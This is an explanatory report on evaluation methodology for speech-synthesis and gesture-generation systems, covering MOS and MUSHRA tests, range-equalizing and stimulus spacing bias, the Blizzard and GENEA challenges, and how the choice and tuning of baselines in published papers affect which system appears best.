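# How baseline choice and test design change the rankings of speech-synthesis and gesture-generation systems

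## How do researchers decide which speech or gesture system is better?

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio for products such as screen readers, navigation systems and voice assistants. Most current systems learn from recordings. A program often converts the spelling into speech sounds first. One neural network then predicts the acoustic features of the speech, and another, called a vocoder, turns those features into a waveform.

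Voice conversion starts from a recording instead of text, keeping the words and changing the speaker. Film dubbing, spoken translation and anonymisation all make speech from other speech, but Bailly, André and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* that these uses can have opposite requirements. Translated speech should still sound like the original speaker, while anonymised speech should not.

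Gesture-generation systems produce an animated character's body and hand movements from its speech. They take the audio, the transcript or both, and return a sequence of poses. In the first large comparison of such systems, in 2020, each pose covered 15 upper-body joints, and the systems produced 20 poses per second.

Researchers ask people to judge the systems, because none of these tasks has a single right answer. An actor can read a sentence well in many ways, and a speaker who tells the same story twice will not repeat the same gestures. A program that measures the distance between a system's output and one stored recording therefore penalises good output that differs from the recording. More refined automatic measures exist, but they follow human opinion poorly. *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer et al., 2026) compared 16 of them with listeners' ratings of speech, and only its own measure kept a rank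 correlation above 0.5 (1 means the same order) for every kind of speech and every question. In the 2020 gesture comparison, the entry closest to a real actor in average jerk, a measure of how smoothly the body moves, got the lowest ratings for looking human.

### The shared tests

King (2014), in *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech*, calls a listening test the only sure way to show that a new method is superior. But a single paper's listening test usually compares the new method with one baseline (an existing system included for comparison), and the same researchers have usually built both. The Blizzard Challenge, which Alan Black and Keiichi Tokuda founded in 2005, puts many systems into one test. Its organisers release a common set of recordings, and typically 10 to 20 groups spend a few months building a voice from it. The organisers then send out unseen sentences, collect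 the audio a few days later and play it to a large pool of listeners, typically more than 500. All groups use the same speaker's recordings because listeners may prefer one person's voice to another's. The published results identify systems by letters, and the organisers insist that the Challenge is not a competition.

SynSIG's home page for the series, *Blizzard Challenge*, lists an edition for every year from 2005 to 2023 except 2022. The series continued in 2025, when seven teams built voices for Bildts, a regional language that roughly 6,000 people speak in the Dutch province of Friesland (Coler, 2025, *The Blizzard Challenge 2025*).

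Gesture research had no such test until 2020, when the first GENEA (Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents) Challenge was held. Its organisers modelled it partly on Blizzard and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. According to *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021), papers before the challenge compared a new system with at most one or two earlier ones, and many compared it with none. Each paper also used its own data and showed the gestures on its own figure, which could be anything from a stick drawing to a physical robot.

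The 2020 Challenge removed those differences. All teams trained their systems on the same 3 hours and 40 minutes of one male actor's speech and recorded movements (motion capture), and the organisers rendered every system's output on the same character. Sixteen teams signed up and five finished. The test compared their entries with two published baselines, the actor's own movements, and the actor's movements paired with the wrong stretch of speech.

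### A MOS test from start to finish

The most common listening test produces a mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of a system, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. The format comes from telephony, where the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, standardised it as P.800. The ITU's later P.808 procedure moves the test from the laboratory to online workers (summarised in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, 2025). *Le Challenge Blizzard 2023* (Perrotin, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2023 Blizzard Challenge ran its listening tests.

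Eighteen teams entered the main task, which was to build a French voice from 51 hours of one woman reading audiobooks. For comparison, the organisers added two baselines, Tacotron2 and FastSpeech2, which they trained on the same recordings.

The teams had synthesised far more sentences than any listener could hear, so the organisers kept those on which the systems differed most by an acoustic distance measure. This makes differences easier to find, but the average ratings may not match those listeners would give the same systems on ordinary text.

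Most of the listeners came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. They certified that they were native French speakers without hearing problems, wore headphones and earned £10 an hour. The rest were volunteers from mailing lists, who did not have to speak French. The organisers excluded anyone who used only one or two of the five points on the scale throughout, which removed two of the 363 people in the speech-quality test.

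Before rating anything, each listener heard one sentence from ten systems, because the organisers wanted listeners to know the range in advance and use the whole scale. Listeners then rated the samples one at a time, with the text on the screen, and had to play each one to the end. The instruction was "Please evaluate the quality of the audio", and the scale ran from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

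Earlier Blizzard tests asked instead about naturalness, or how much the speech sounds like a person talking. A clean but robotic voice could score well on quality and badly on naturalness, yet papers report both scores as "MOS".

### The average and its uncertainty

If a system receives $N$ ratings $r_1, \dots, r_N$, its score and the standard deviation of its ratings are

$$\text{MOS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - \text{MOS})^2}.$$

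Another sample of listeners would have given a slightly different average. The 95% confidence interval expresses how different:

$$\text{MOS} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.98 for 140 ratings. Because $N$ sits under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many ratings.

*The Blizzard Challenge 2009* (King and Karaiskos, 2009) gives the figures needed to work this out. One English task was to build a voice from about an hour of speech, and the naturalness results for three of the best entries are below. The intervals are calculated from the printed means, which have only one decimal place.

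| System | MOS | Standard deviation | Ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3.7 | 0.92 | 141 | 3.55 to 3.85 |
| K | 3.6 | 0.89 | 140 | 3.45 to 3.75 |
| I | 3.3 | 0.98 | 141 | 3.14 to 3.46 |

The intervals of S and K overlap for most of their length, so the lead of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. K and I are harder to judge by eye because their intervals barely touch. The formula also usually understates the uncertainty because it treats all ratings as independent. Ratings are related when they come from the same listener or concern the same sentence, since a strict listener marks down several samples and an awkward sentence lowers every rating it gets.

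Blizzard's organisers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on paired ratings to decide whether two systems really differed. The test sorts the differences within pairs by size and checks whether the large ones favour one system more often than chance would allow. It suits opinion scores because it does not assume they follow a bell curve.

Testing many pairs of voices makes it more likely that some will look different by chance. The English task above had 19 voices, including the human speaker, which makes 171 pairs. At a threshold of 0.01, one or two of those pairs would probably look different even if all the voices were equally good. King and Karaiskos therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, and concluded that no synthesiser in the task was clearly more natural than the rest. King concedes that such conservative tests sometimes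 miss interesting differences.

### Other ways of asking

In a pairwise comparison, people hear or watch two samples and say which is better. They don't have to interpret a rating scale, and each system's score is the share of comparisons it wins. This method can detect finer differences than a MOS test, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of systems.

MUSHRA puts several systems side by side on one screen, together with a known reference and deliberately poor samples called anchors, which fix part of the scale. The 2023 Blizzard organisers used a version of it for the entries with the best quality scores. Listeners heard a recording of the real speaker, rated five or six unlabelled samples of the same sentence from 0 to 100, and then sorted them and listened again. One of the unlabelled samples was the recording itself, and the organisers dropped listeners who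 gave it less than 80 on average, about a third of their paid participants. The test had no low anchor. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* that no true MUSHRA test exists for TTS because there is no low anchor. The 2020 GENEA test used a similar screen for video clips, also without a low anchor.

In best-worst scaling, people see a small set of samples, often four, and pick only the best and the worst. A system's score is the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared.

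A difference between two systems may show up in one test format but not in another. Bailly and colleagues report that the best recent synthesisers match human recordings when listeners rate isolated sentences one at a time, but that closer comparisons of the same sentences still reveal weaknesses.

### Score, order and significant difference

A test of this kind can give up to three kinds of result, which papers often conflate. A score is a number on the scale, such as 3.7. Sorting the scores always gives a ranking, even when the differences between them are due only to chance. A significant difference is a gap between two systems that is too large to attribute to chance under a stated statistical test.

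Of all the results, scores transfer least well from one test to another. Blizzard kept a few old systems in its test each year as fixed reference points. One of these, Festival, scored 3.0 in 2007, 3.3 in 2008 and 2.9 in 2009. The sentences, listeners and competing systems had all changed, and King and Karaiskos warn against comparing absolute scores across years. They stress the change in competitors, because listeners tend to spread their ratings over whatever range of quality they hear (range-equalizing bias). The ranking was more stable. In both 2008 and 2009, human speech ranked above Festival, which ranked above a benchmark called HTS 2005.

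Ordering systems by mean score can mislead. King and Karaiskos ordered the systems in their plots this way but added that the sequence "cannot be interpreted as a ranking". In their main English task, system S averaged 4.2 and system K 3.8, and the difference was not significant. In the main Mandarin task, the top two systems averaged 4.1 and 3.8, a smaller gap that was significant. Each Mandarin system had 370 ratings, whereas a scripting error had left English system S with only 163.

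Significance tests usually establish only a partial order, in which some pairs of systems have a winner and others do not. In the Mandarin intelligibility test, systems L, F and C did not differ significantly from one another, but only L was significantly better than all the remaining systems. F and C were therefore statistically level with L and also with at least one system that L had beaten.

A finding of no significant difference does not show that two systems are equal. Cooper and colleagues tell reviewers to be cautious with claims of equivalence, because a small or careless test will miss differences that exist.

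The 2020 GENEA results follow the same pattern, with systems ranked differently on motion realism (how much the movement looks like a real person's) than on speech–gesture alignment (how well the movement fits the speech). Raters judged realism from silent clips, and that test separated 24 of the 28 pairs. The alignment test separated 29 of 36. The baseline that worked from text alone beat three of the five entries on median realism but only one on median alignment.

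A rank reversal occurs when two systems change places between tests. If neither test found a significant difference between them, the reversal may be noise. If both found significant differences, but in opposite directions, something in the test design has changed the result. The effect of changing a test's baselines, wording, raters or presentation can therefore be judged by whether the scores, the order and the significant differences each stay the same.

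## Why does a system's score depend on which other systems are in the test?

Listeners rate a voice partly by comparing it with the others in the same session, so the same recording can get a different score when the other voices change. The best-known form of this effect is range-equalizing bias, which King and Karaiskos warned about. In the extreme case, raters give the worst sample they hear the lowest score and the best sample the highest, however much the two differ in quality.

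### The psychology of rating scales

Psychologists met the problem with simpler material than speech. People rated lifted weights, the size of squares, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of faces, and their ratings of the same item changed with the mix of other items. The ratings followed a common pattern, range-frequency theory, which Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes as

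$$J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i.$$

$J_i$ is the judgement of item $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1. $R_i$ is the item's position between the lowest and highest items in the session, so an item halfway between them has $R = 0.5$. $F_i$ is the share of the session's items that rank below it. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, sets how much $R_i$ and $F_i$ each count. On a five-point scale the rating is $1 + 4J_i$.

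To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a synthetic voice has a true quality of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and $w$ is 0.5. In a test whose voices range in quality from 10 to 90, with 90% of them worse than this one, $R$ is 70/80 = 0.875 and $F$ is 0.9, so the rating is 4.55. If every voice below 60 is removed and 40% of the remaining voices are worse than this one, $R$ falls to 20/30 = 0.67, $F$ falls to 0.4, and the rating falls to 3.13, although the voice itself is the same.

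In Parducci's own example, people turned over cards to win small sums of money and rated each win from 1 (very dissatisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). One group won between 1 and 21 cents, usually near the top of that range. Another group won between 7 and 27 cents, usually near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents a card, but the first group's mean rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With $w$ at 0.5, the formula gives 4.5 and 3.5.

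Audio researchers took much of their vocabulary for these effects from E. C. Poulton's *Bias in Quantifying Judgments* (1989). Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, explains two of Poulton's terms. Range-equalizing bias is raters' tendency to stretch or shrink the scale to fit the range of samples in the test. Stimulus spacing bias is their tendency to space the scores evenly between the two ends of the scale. If most samples are good, raters spread the good ones out and give some of them lower scores. In Parducci's formula, range-equalizing bias corresponds roughly to $R$ and stimulus spacing bias to $F$.

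### Fixed anchors do not fix the scale

Scores in a MUSHRA test can depend on the other samples in it, even though every listener hears the same reference and the same anchors. In 2007 Zieliński and three colleagues varied the other samples while keeping the anchors constant. Changing the spacing of the samples shifted scores by up to 22% of the scale, and changing their range shifted scores by up to 13%.

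Zieliński's 2015 experiment isolated the spacing effect. Zieliński degraded a 20-second jazz-rock clip by cutting off the high frequencies at different points, and made two sets of 11 versions, one mostly good and the other mostly poor. Both sets ranged from the same untouched recording to the same low anchor, and six versions were in both. Separate groups of listeners, 120 people in all, each rated one set. The middle anchor was identical in both sets, but its scores differed by 27.3 points on the 100-point scale. The gap between the two sets' scores was largest in the middle of the scale and shrank towards its ends, as the theory predicts for sets with the same endpoints.

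Zieliński had suspected that the screen layout contributed to the bias, because people might spread out sliders shown side by side. To test this, half of the listeners saw only one slider at a time, but the bias did not shrink. Experienced listeners may resist the bias somewhat better, since earlier tests with them had shown maximum shifts of 17% and 22%, but no one had directly compared experienced and inexperienced listeners.

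Balyka and Zielinski (2025), in *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests*, had more than 120 untrained listeners use scales with and without labels, and found that the spacing of the samples distorted the scale more than the labels did. A score in the band marked "good" therefore does not show that listeners would call the system good in another test, and Zielinski (2016), in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, advises researchers not to read scores that way. Changing the anchors also moves the scale, though Schinkel-Bielefeld et al. found that expert listeners shifted their ratings by at most 60% of the change in the anchor.

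### Retesting the best of 187 systems

These experiments used music and artificial damage. To measure the effect on synthetic speech, researchers needed many systems with known scores, and they got these from a dataset called BVCC. Erica Cooper and Junichi Yamagishi of Japan's National Institute of Informatics created it for *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021). They collected samples from 187 systems, counting human recordings as systems, and had listeners rate them all in one MOS test. Most came from past Blizzard Challenges and the related Voice Conversion Challenges, and the rest came from ESPnet-TTS, an open-source toolkit. No earlier listening test had included such a variety of synthetic speech.

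Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, then removed the weaker systems in stages, running new tests with the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 of the 187 systems by original score. The new tests reused 32 of the original 38 recordings from each system. All 200 new listeners were native English speakers, and each took part in only one test. Listeners heard between 176 and 186 samples in every test, so those in the smallest test heard 16 samples from each system instead of one or two. They rated overall quality from "very bad" to "very good".

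| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original test, top 11 | Largest fall in a system's MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | 2 | – | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | .83 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | .68 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | .63 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | .31 | 1.28 |

System G from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge had the largest fall, 1.28 points, and came last in the test of 11. Chance cannot explain a fall this large. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, sampling noise would rarely move a system's mean by more than 0.15 between tests of 304 and 384 ratings. Even if correlation between ratings doubled that figure, it would still be far below 1.28. A system that reached the top 11 partly by luck would also tend to score lower on a retest, but this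 drop would be no larger than the sampling noise.

Scores fell most for the systems near the bottom of each test and rose for a few of the best. The biggest rise was 0.15, for the professional audiobook reader whose recordings the 2016 Blizzard teams had used for training. This is what one would expect if listeners use more of the low end of the scale when the bad systems are removed. In the original test, no listener gave any sample from the top 11 a rating of 1, but many did when those 11 were tested alone.

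However, the stretching was incomplete. Listeners who heard only the best systems still chose high ratings more often than low ones, so they must have come with some idea of good and bad speech. Parducci's formula leaves out those earlier ideas if the session is the only context included.

With more of the scale available, listeners also separated more pairs. The 11 best systems form 55 pairs, and the number with a significant difference rose from 2 to 25. More ratings per system account for little of this rise, because the test of 93 systems had fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original and still separated 11 pairs. Some of the rise may come from the Bonferroni correction that Cooper and Yamagishi applied, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. They do not state what number they used, but if they counted every pair in each test, the threshold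 was much easier to meet in the smaller tests, since 187 systems form 17,391 pairs and 11 systems form 55.

Five of the 11 systems were recordings of human speakers, so 30 of the 55 pairs match a person with a machine and only 15 match two synthesisers. Some of the new significant differences may be between people and machines, which are less useful to a researcher choosing between two synthesisers. The result still supports Cooper and Yamagishi's advice to keep the range of quality narrow when the aim is to tell similar systems apart. The drawback is that a good system may get a poor score because the others in the test are better.

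### Old systems beside new ones

Cooper and Yamagishi changed the range by removing weak systems. Adding strong ones has a similar effect on scores. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best system for each older synthesis technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, three in all, and tested them for naturalness beside four modern neural systems. The old systems' scores fell by a full point. Listeners had better systems to compare them with, although they still rated the modern systems below a human voice.

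Parducci's card experiment is a close parallel. If the experimenter had replaced half of the 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins, players would have earned more, but by the formula their average rating would have dropped from 4.5 to 4.0, because the new maximum would have made every smaller win look worse.

The three old systems kept their order in the 2022 test, but Cooper and Yamagishi note that one significant difference between two of them disappeared. The better systems took up the top of the scale and pushed the old systems' scores closer together. The reverse happened when the weak systems were removed from the BVCC tests. A researcher could therefore claim a proven winner between those two old systems from the 2013 results but not from the 2022 results.

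Le Maguer, King and Harte extended the work with four experiments in *The Limits of the Mean Opinion Score for Speech Synthesis Evaluation* (2024). Adding lower-quality systems affected the scores, as did adding higher-quality ones, according to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary by ADAPT, the Irish research centre that led the work. The paper recommends more robust methods such as MUSHRA until something better exists. Zieliński's experiments suggest that MUSHRA would at best reduce the problem, since the same clip's score could still shift by a quarter of the scale.

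Tacotron 2, a Google system that Blizzard used as a baseline in 2023, has received lower scores in later papers. Shen and colleagues reported a MOS of 4.53 when they introduced it in 2018, and described its quality as close to that of human speech. Hayashi and colleagues reported 4.20 in their 2020 paper on ESPnet-TTS, and Li, Han and Mesgarani reported 3.01 in their 2022 paper on their own system, StyleTTS. Cooper and Yamagishi, who collected the three figures, suggest that better competitors may be pushing the score down, as in an unplanned version of their own experiment.

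The series is weak evidence on its own. The three tests differed in their listeners, sentences, training data, vocoders and even the steps on the rating scale, so a system called Tacotron 2 in one paper may not sound the same as in another. *Voice Mapping of Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) provides slightly better evidence. In its survey, which does not include the 3.01, published scores run from 3.70 to 4.53 for Tacotron 2 and from 3.83 to 4.32 for FastSpeech 2. The lowest score for each system comes from the same earlier study, so something about that test, such as its listeners, materials or other systems, probably lowered both.

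### Can a change of context reverse the order?

In all of these experiments the scores moved a great deal. Whether baselines can also change the order of two other systems depends on how listeners turn what they hear into a number. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) write a rating as

$$G_{ik} = J_k(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is how good item $i$ seems to the rater and $J_k$ is the function that turns that impression into a rating in context $k$. If context affects only $J_k$, and $J_k$ always rises with $s$, then the better of two samples gets the higher rating in every context. Range-frequency theory has this property, because a better sample has a higher $R$ and never a lower $F$.

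A MOS is an average over many samples, so the argument needs one more step. If a change of context simply stretches or shifts the scale, then $J_k(s) = a_k + b_k s$ with $b_k$ positive, and the gap between systems A and B is

$$\text{MOS}_k(A) - \text{MOS}_k(B) = b_k(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B).$$

The baselines can change $b_k$, which widens or narrows the gap but cannot change its sign. Adding weak baselines could therefore turn a significant win into a statistical tie, but never into a loss.

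The argument no longer holds if the scale changes non-linearly. Suppose that system A produces two sentences of quality 50, while system B produces one of quality 20 and one of quality 75. In a test with samples spread evenly from 0 to 100, the formula with $w = 0.5$ gives A an average judgement of 0.50 and B 0.475, so A wins. Now suppose that the other systems crowd between 50 and 75, so that 10% of all samples lie below 20, 20% below 50 and 80% below 75. The judgements of the qualities 20, 50 and 75 become 0.15, 0.35 and 0.775. A now averages 0.35 and B 0.46, so B wins, although every listener still ranks the sentences in the same order. The crowding has widened the gap between the judgements of B's good sentence and A's ordinary ones. The ranking can reverse in this way only if one system is much less consistent than the other, and a system that is better on every sentence cannot lose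 this way.

Noise is a more common cause of swaps. If two systems' true means differ by 0.05 in a wide test, and each system gets 304 ratings with a standard deviation of 1, they will finish in the wrong order about 27% of the time. If a narrower test increases the gap to 0.25 with the same number of ratings, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Two tests can therefore produce different rankings even when the true order is the same.

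The BVCC retests fit this account fairly well. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs, was .24 between the original test and the test of 11 systems, so about 21 of the 55 pairs changed places. The two pairs that differed significantly in the original test kept their order and remained significantly different. None of the pairs that swapped had differed significantly in the original test. Cooper and Yamagishi do not report how many of the swapped pairs differed significantly in the new test, but any that did would not contradict the original test, which found no significant difference between them.

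The retest order was probably more accurate. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked research teams to build software that predicts listeners' ratings of the best BVCC systems in the narrow tests. The organisers supplied no new training ratings and told teams to use the original ones. For the top 23 systems, the rank correlation between predictions and listeners' ratings was between .51 and .79 for most programs, but one reached .95. Software cannot predict random variation, so the narrow test must have ranked those systems mostly by audible properties of the speech.

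System G's drop in rank is harder to explain as noise. It was among the top 11 in the original test, but it came last of all the synthesisers in both the test of 23 and the test of 11, with different listeners each time. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that its original ranking was unreliable. Alternatively, listeners may have noticed different faults when the test included no worse systems.

That possibility matters because speech has no single quality $s$. A voice can be clean but flat, or lively but noisy, so listeners must weigh cleanness against liveliness. Suppose they rescale each quality separately to the range in the test and then average the two. System A scores 60 for cleanness and 80 for liveliness, and system B scores 90 for cleanness and 60 for liveliness.

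| Range of the systems in the test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanness 50 to 100, liveliness 0 to 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness 0 to 100, liveliness 50 to 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

When all the baselines are fairly clean, system A's noise stands out and system B wins. When some baselines are very noisy, A's noise seems minor and A wins. The ranking changes even though listeners' hearing is the same and the scores contain no random error, so a researcher could reverse the result unintentionally through the choice of baselines.

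Research on choice gives some reason to think that a system's score can depend on the other systems in the test. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, describe simple scalability, the principle that each option has a fixed strength that does not depend on the other options. Several effects violate it. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when a more extreme alternative makes it the middle one. For example, adding a third system that is very clean but very flat might lead listeners to choose a moderately clean and flat one more often. The effect concerns choices from a set, so it bears more directly on best-worst tests than on MOS tests, where listeners rate one sample at a time.

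### A reversal among recent speech codecs

The BVCC systems date from 2021 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with text-to-speech systems from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test used neural speech codecs, which compress speech for transmission and rebuild it at the other end. In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had paid online listeners rate four high-quality codecs with a new version of MUSHRA. Listeners heard one codec at a time beside a fixed reference and a fixed anchor, so that no other codec could affect its score.

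When the anchor was a recording badly compressed with Opus, a common codec, at 6 kilobits per second, the codec Stablecodec scored below the codec ESC. Lechler and Balić checked the number of responses, careless raters, where the listeners lived and the test setup, and found no cause. They repeated the test of both codecs and got the same order. With a better anchor (Opus at 9 kilobits per second), Stablecodec scored above ESC.

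Only the anchor had changed, and the result was repeated, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Lechler and Balić do not report whether the two codecs differed significantly under each anchor, so this is not yet a strict reversal. They suspect that the distortions in the weaker anchor affected how listeners heard the two codecs, which would be an example of listeners weighing several qualities. But Stablecodec also scored below ESC in an ordinary MOS test, where no anchor accompanied each sample, and they could not explain that.

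## How do baseline choices in published papers make it hard to tell which system is best?

The people who build a new system also choose the baselines for its paper, and they usually pick a few older systems. Ranking the whole field therefore means combining results from many small tests that have few systems in common.

### What two wins over the same baseline prove

If system A beats baseline C in one paper and system B beats C in another, the two results don't show whether A or B is better. Comparing the sizes of the wins is not a reliable way to decide. A could lead C by 0.8 points of MOS and B lead C by only 0.5 because range-equalizing bias stretched the scale more in A's test than in B's.

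A second shared reference would help. If both tests also include the same human recordings, H, then in each test $k$

$$\frac{\text{MOS}_k(A)-\text{MOS}_k(C)}{\text{MOS}_k(H)-\text{MOS}_k(C)} = \frac{\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_C}{\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_C},$$

and the stretch cancels out. This works only if the scale shifts and stretches evenly and the two tests use similar material and raters. Without a human reference, even this rough conversion is impossible.

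If systems A and B have each been compared with the same baseline C in pairwise tests, those results can be used to estimate how A would do against B. Assuming that every system has one fixed strength, as Elo ratings also do, the odds of A beating B (wins divided by losses) equal the odds of A beating C divided by the odds of B beating C. The estimate is much less precise when C is weak.

| Comparison | Wins out of 200 | 95% interval for A's win rate against B |
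|---|---|---|
| A directly against B | A 120 | 53% to 67% |
| A and B each against C, where C is as good as B | A 120, B 100 | 50% to 69% |
| A and B each against a weak C | A 193, B 190 | 35% to 80% |

When two papers compare their new systems, A and B, with the same weak baseline, C, both can report that people preferred the new system at least 95% of the time. B could still be clearly better than A, because the estimate of the difference between them depends entirely on the 17 votes that C won.

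### How few systems researchers compare directly

Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard*, examined 24 papers on 3D gesture generation published since 2022 at leading graphics and vision conferences. For each of the 276 pairs of systems, they looked for a human evaluation in either paper that included both, and found one for 19 pairs, just under 7%. Another 55 pairs shared a baseline, but for 36 of these the baseline dated from 2021 or earlier. Nagy and colleagues consider such baselines too weak to show which of two systems is better when either might be the best available.

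Nagy, Voss and colleagues repeated their count a year later in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2025, revised 2026). Across 26 papers from 2023 to 2025, they again found direct comparisons for 19 pairs of systems, this time out of 325. Ten of the 19 were against weak baselines published with a dataset, which leaves nine between other systems. About 77% of the 325 pairs had neither a direct comparison nor a shared baseline.

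Some missing comparisons are unavoidable, since nobody in 2023 could test a system from 2025. But if each paper had tested two earlier systems from the list, there would be 49 compared pairs instead of 19. Connecting 26 systems through direct comparisons takes at least 25 pairs, so with 19 the systems fall into at least seven groups with no direct comparison between them. Older shared baselines connect some of these groups, but only through indirect estimates like the one shown above.

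According to a table in the supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, 12 of the 26 papers also do not compare their systems with human motion capture. The count was two of the nine papers from 2023, five of the nine from 2024 and five of the eight from 2025. For two of the 12, the table lists no question about realism or alignment. The numbers are small, but Nagy and colleagues call the trend worrying.

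### How a baseline gets weaker without anyone intending it

Gesture researchers train their systems on many datasets. Among the 24 systems in the 2024 survey, eight used a motion-capture dataset called BEAT, six used one made from TED talks and five used the Trinity dataset. Another 16 datasets each appeared in three papers or fewer. Researchers who want to test an older system on their own data therefore often have to retrain it.

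No automatic measure of gesture quality is reliable, so developers choose a system's final version and settings by watching its output. The original paper does not record this judgement, so it is lost when the system is retrained. Nagy and colleagues report that retrained copies often fail to match the originals and may, for example, produce jittery movement.

Tuning a new system but not its baseline can have a large effect on the comparison. If a system's true MOS varies across settings with a standard deviation of 0.2, developers who try ten settings and keep the best gain about 0.3 over a typical setting. If they then run the baseline once, with default settings that suited other data, their system will score about 0.3 higher even when the two designs are equally good.

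*ConvoFusion* (2024) introduced a gesture system of the same name and compared it with rivals that its developers could easily adapt to their task. Two of the retrained rivals, Multi-Context and DiffGesture, produced extremely jittery movement on the BEAT dataset. Both scored above 1,000 on a measure of the distance between generated and real movement, while ConvoFusion scored 271. The developers left these two out of their user study, which was fairer than claiming an easy win, but the study therefore doesn't show how ConvoFusion compares with working versions of them. It did include CaMN, the baseline published with BEAT in 2022, and MLD, a general method for generating human movement that was not designed for speech.

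The choice of training data can even reverse a ranking. *Retrieving Semantics from the Deep* (2024) introduced RAG-Gesture, which looks up suitable gestures in a database, and compared it with CaMN and with EMAGE, the baseline published with BEAT2, a refined version of BEAT. The developers retrained systems where necessary and scored them on a similar distance measure, where lower is better.

| System | One speaker | All 25 speakers |
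|---|---|---|
| EMAGE | 0.570 | 0.692 |
| CaMN | 0.604 | 0.512 |
| RAG-Gesture (best version) | 0.808 | 0.447 |

Of the three systems, RAG-Gesture ranked last with one speaker and first with all speakers, while EMAGE went from first to last. Earlier papers on BEAT2 had reported results only for selected speakers, so testing on all speakers was more demanding for the baselines than their developers' own tests. These rankings come from an automatic measure, but a user study of the same retrained systems would also be affected by the choice of speakers.

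The vocoder is another weak point in speech systems. It usually generates audio from a spectrogram, which records how much energy the speech has in each frequency band at each moment, and it must use the same bands and time steps as the network that predicts the spectrogram. Even then, a vocoder trained only on spectrograms of real recordings may produce buzzing or blurred speech from the smoother spectrograms that a network predicts. Listeners hear only the finished audio, so they mark down the whole system for the vocoder's flaws.

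Sometimes the original code for a published system is missing or hard to run. *SURE-EVAL* (2026) describes a framework for re-running published speech systems under one procedure. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got 12 of 18 released systems working in a single attempt without the framework's workflow, and all 18 with it. Researchers who give up on running a system may compare against an older baseline that is easier to run, or reimplement the system themselves.

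Adapting a system for a shared test can weaken it, even when its own developers do the work. For their joint test, Nagy and colleagues asked the original teams to prepare six gesture systems for BEAT2. The Semantic Gesticulator team removed one of its system's main features, the component that retrieves meaningful gestures. The HoloGest team removed a component that had learned finger movements from outside data, to keep the comparison fair. The DiffuseStyleGesture team had to convert its system's output to another body format, which may have made the movement look worse.

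### DiffuseStyleGesture as a new system and as a baseline

DiffuseStyleGesture also shows how much a system's score can change when other researchers use it as a baseline. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained it on recordings of a single actress. Eighteen people, almost all students from the developers' laboratory, rated clips for human-likeness from 1 to 5. The system averaged 4.11 and the actress's real movements averaged 4.15, a gap well within the margin of error.

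Cheng and Huang (2025) then used DiffuseStyleGesture as a baseline for their own system, HoloGest. Their 30 raters scored real movement at 4.61, HoloGest at 4.47, DiffuseStyleGesture at 3.70 and EMAGE at 3.44. DiffuseStyleGesture was 0.91 below real movement in this test, compared with 0.04 in the earlier one.

It is unclear which version of the system the raters saw. Cheng and Huang label it as retrained in their table of automatic measures but call it the "original" system when they describe the user study. If they used the original, a model trained on one actress had to generate gestures for other speakers. If they retrained it, they may not have tuned it as carefully as Yang's team had.

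Cheng and Huang's handling of the baseline is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Students may have rated their own laboratory's system generously, and Yang's team had tested it against older systems, which would raise its score through range-equalizing bias. The system's limits probably matter too, because it came last on realism in the joint test even though its original developers had retrained it. The original score of 4.11 was therefore a poor guide to how the system would do on other data.

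### Six systems that all came close to human movement

High scores of this kind are common. Nagy and colleagues collected the motion-realism results originally reported for the six systems in their joint test.

| System | Type of test | Result against motion capture |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuseStyleGesture | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 4.11 against 4.15 |
| HoloGest | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 4.47 against 4.61 |
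| ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture | Pairwise comparison | Preferred 43–47% of the time |
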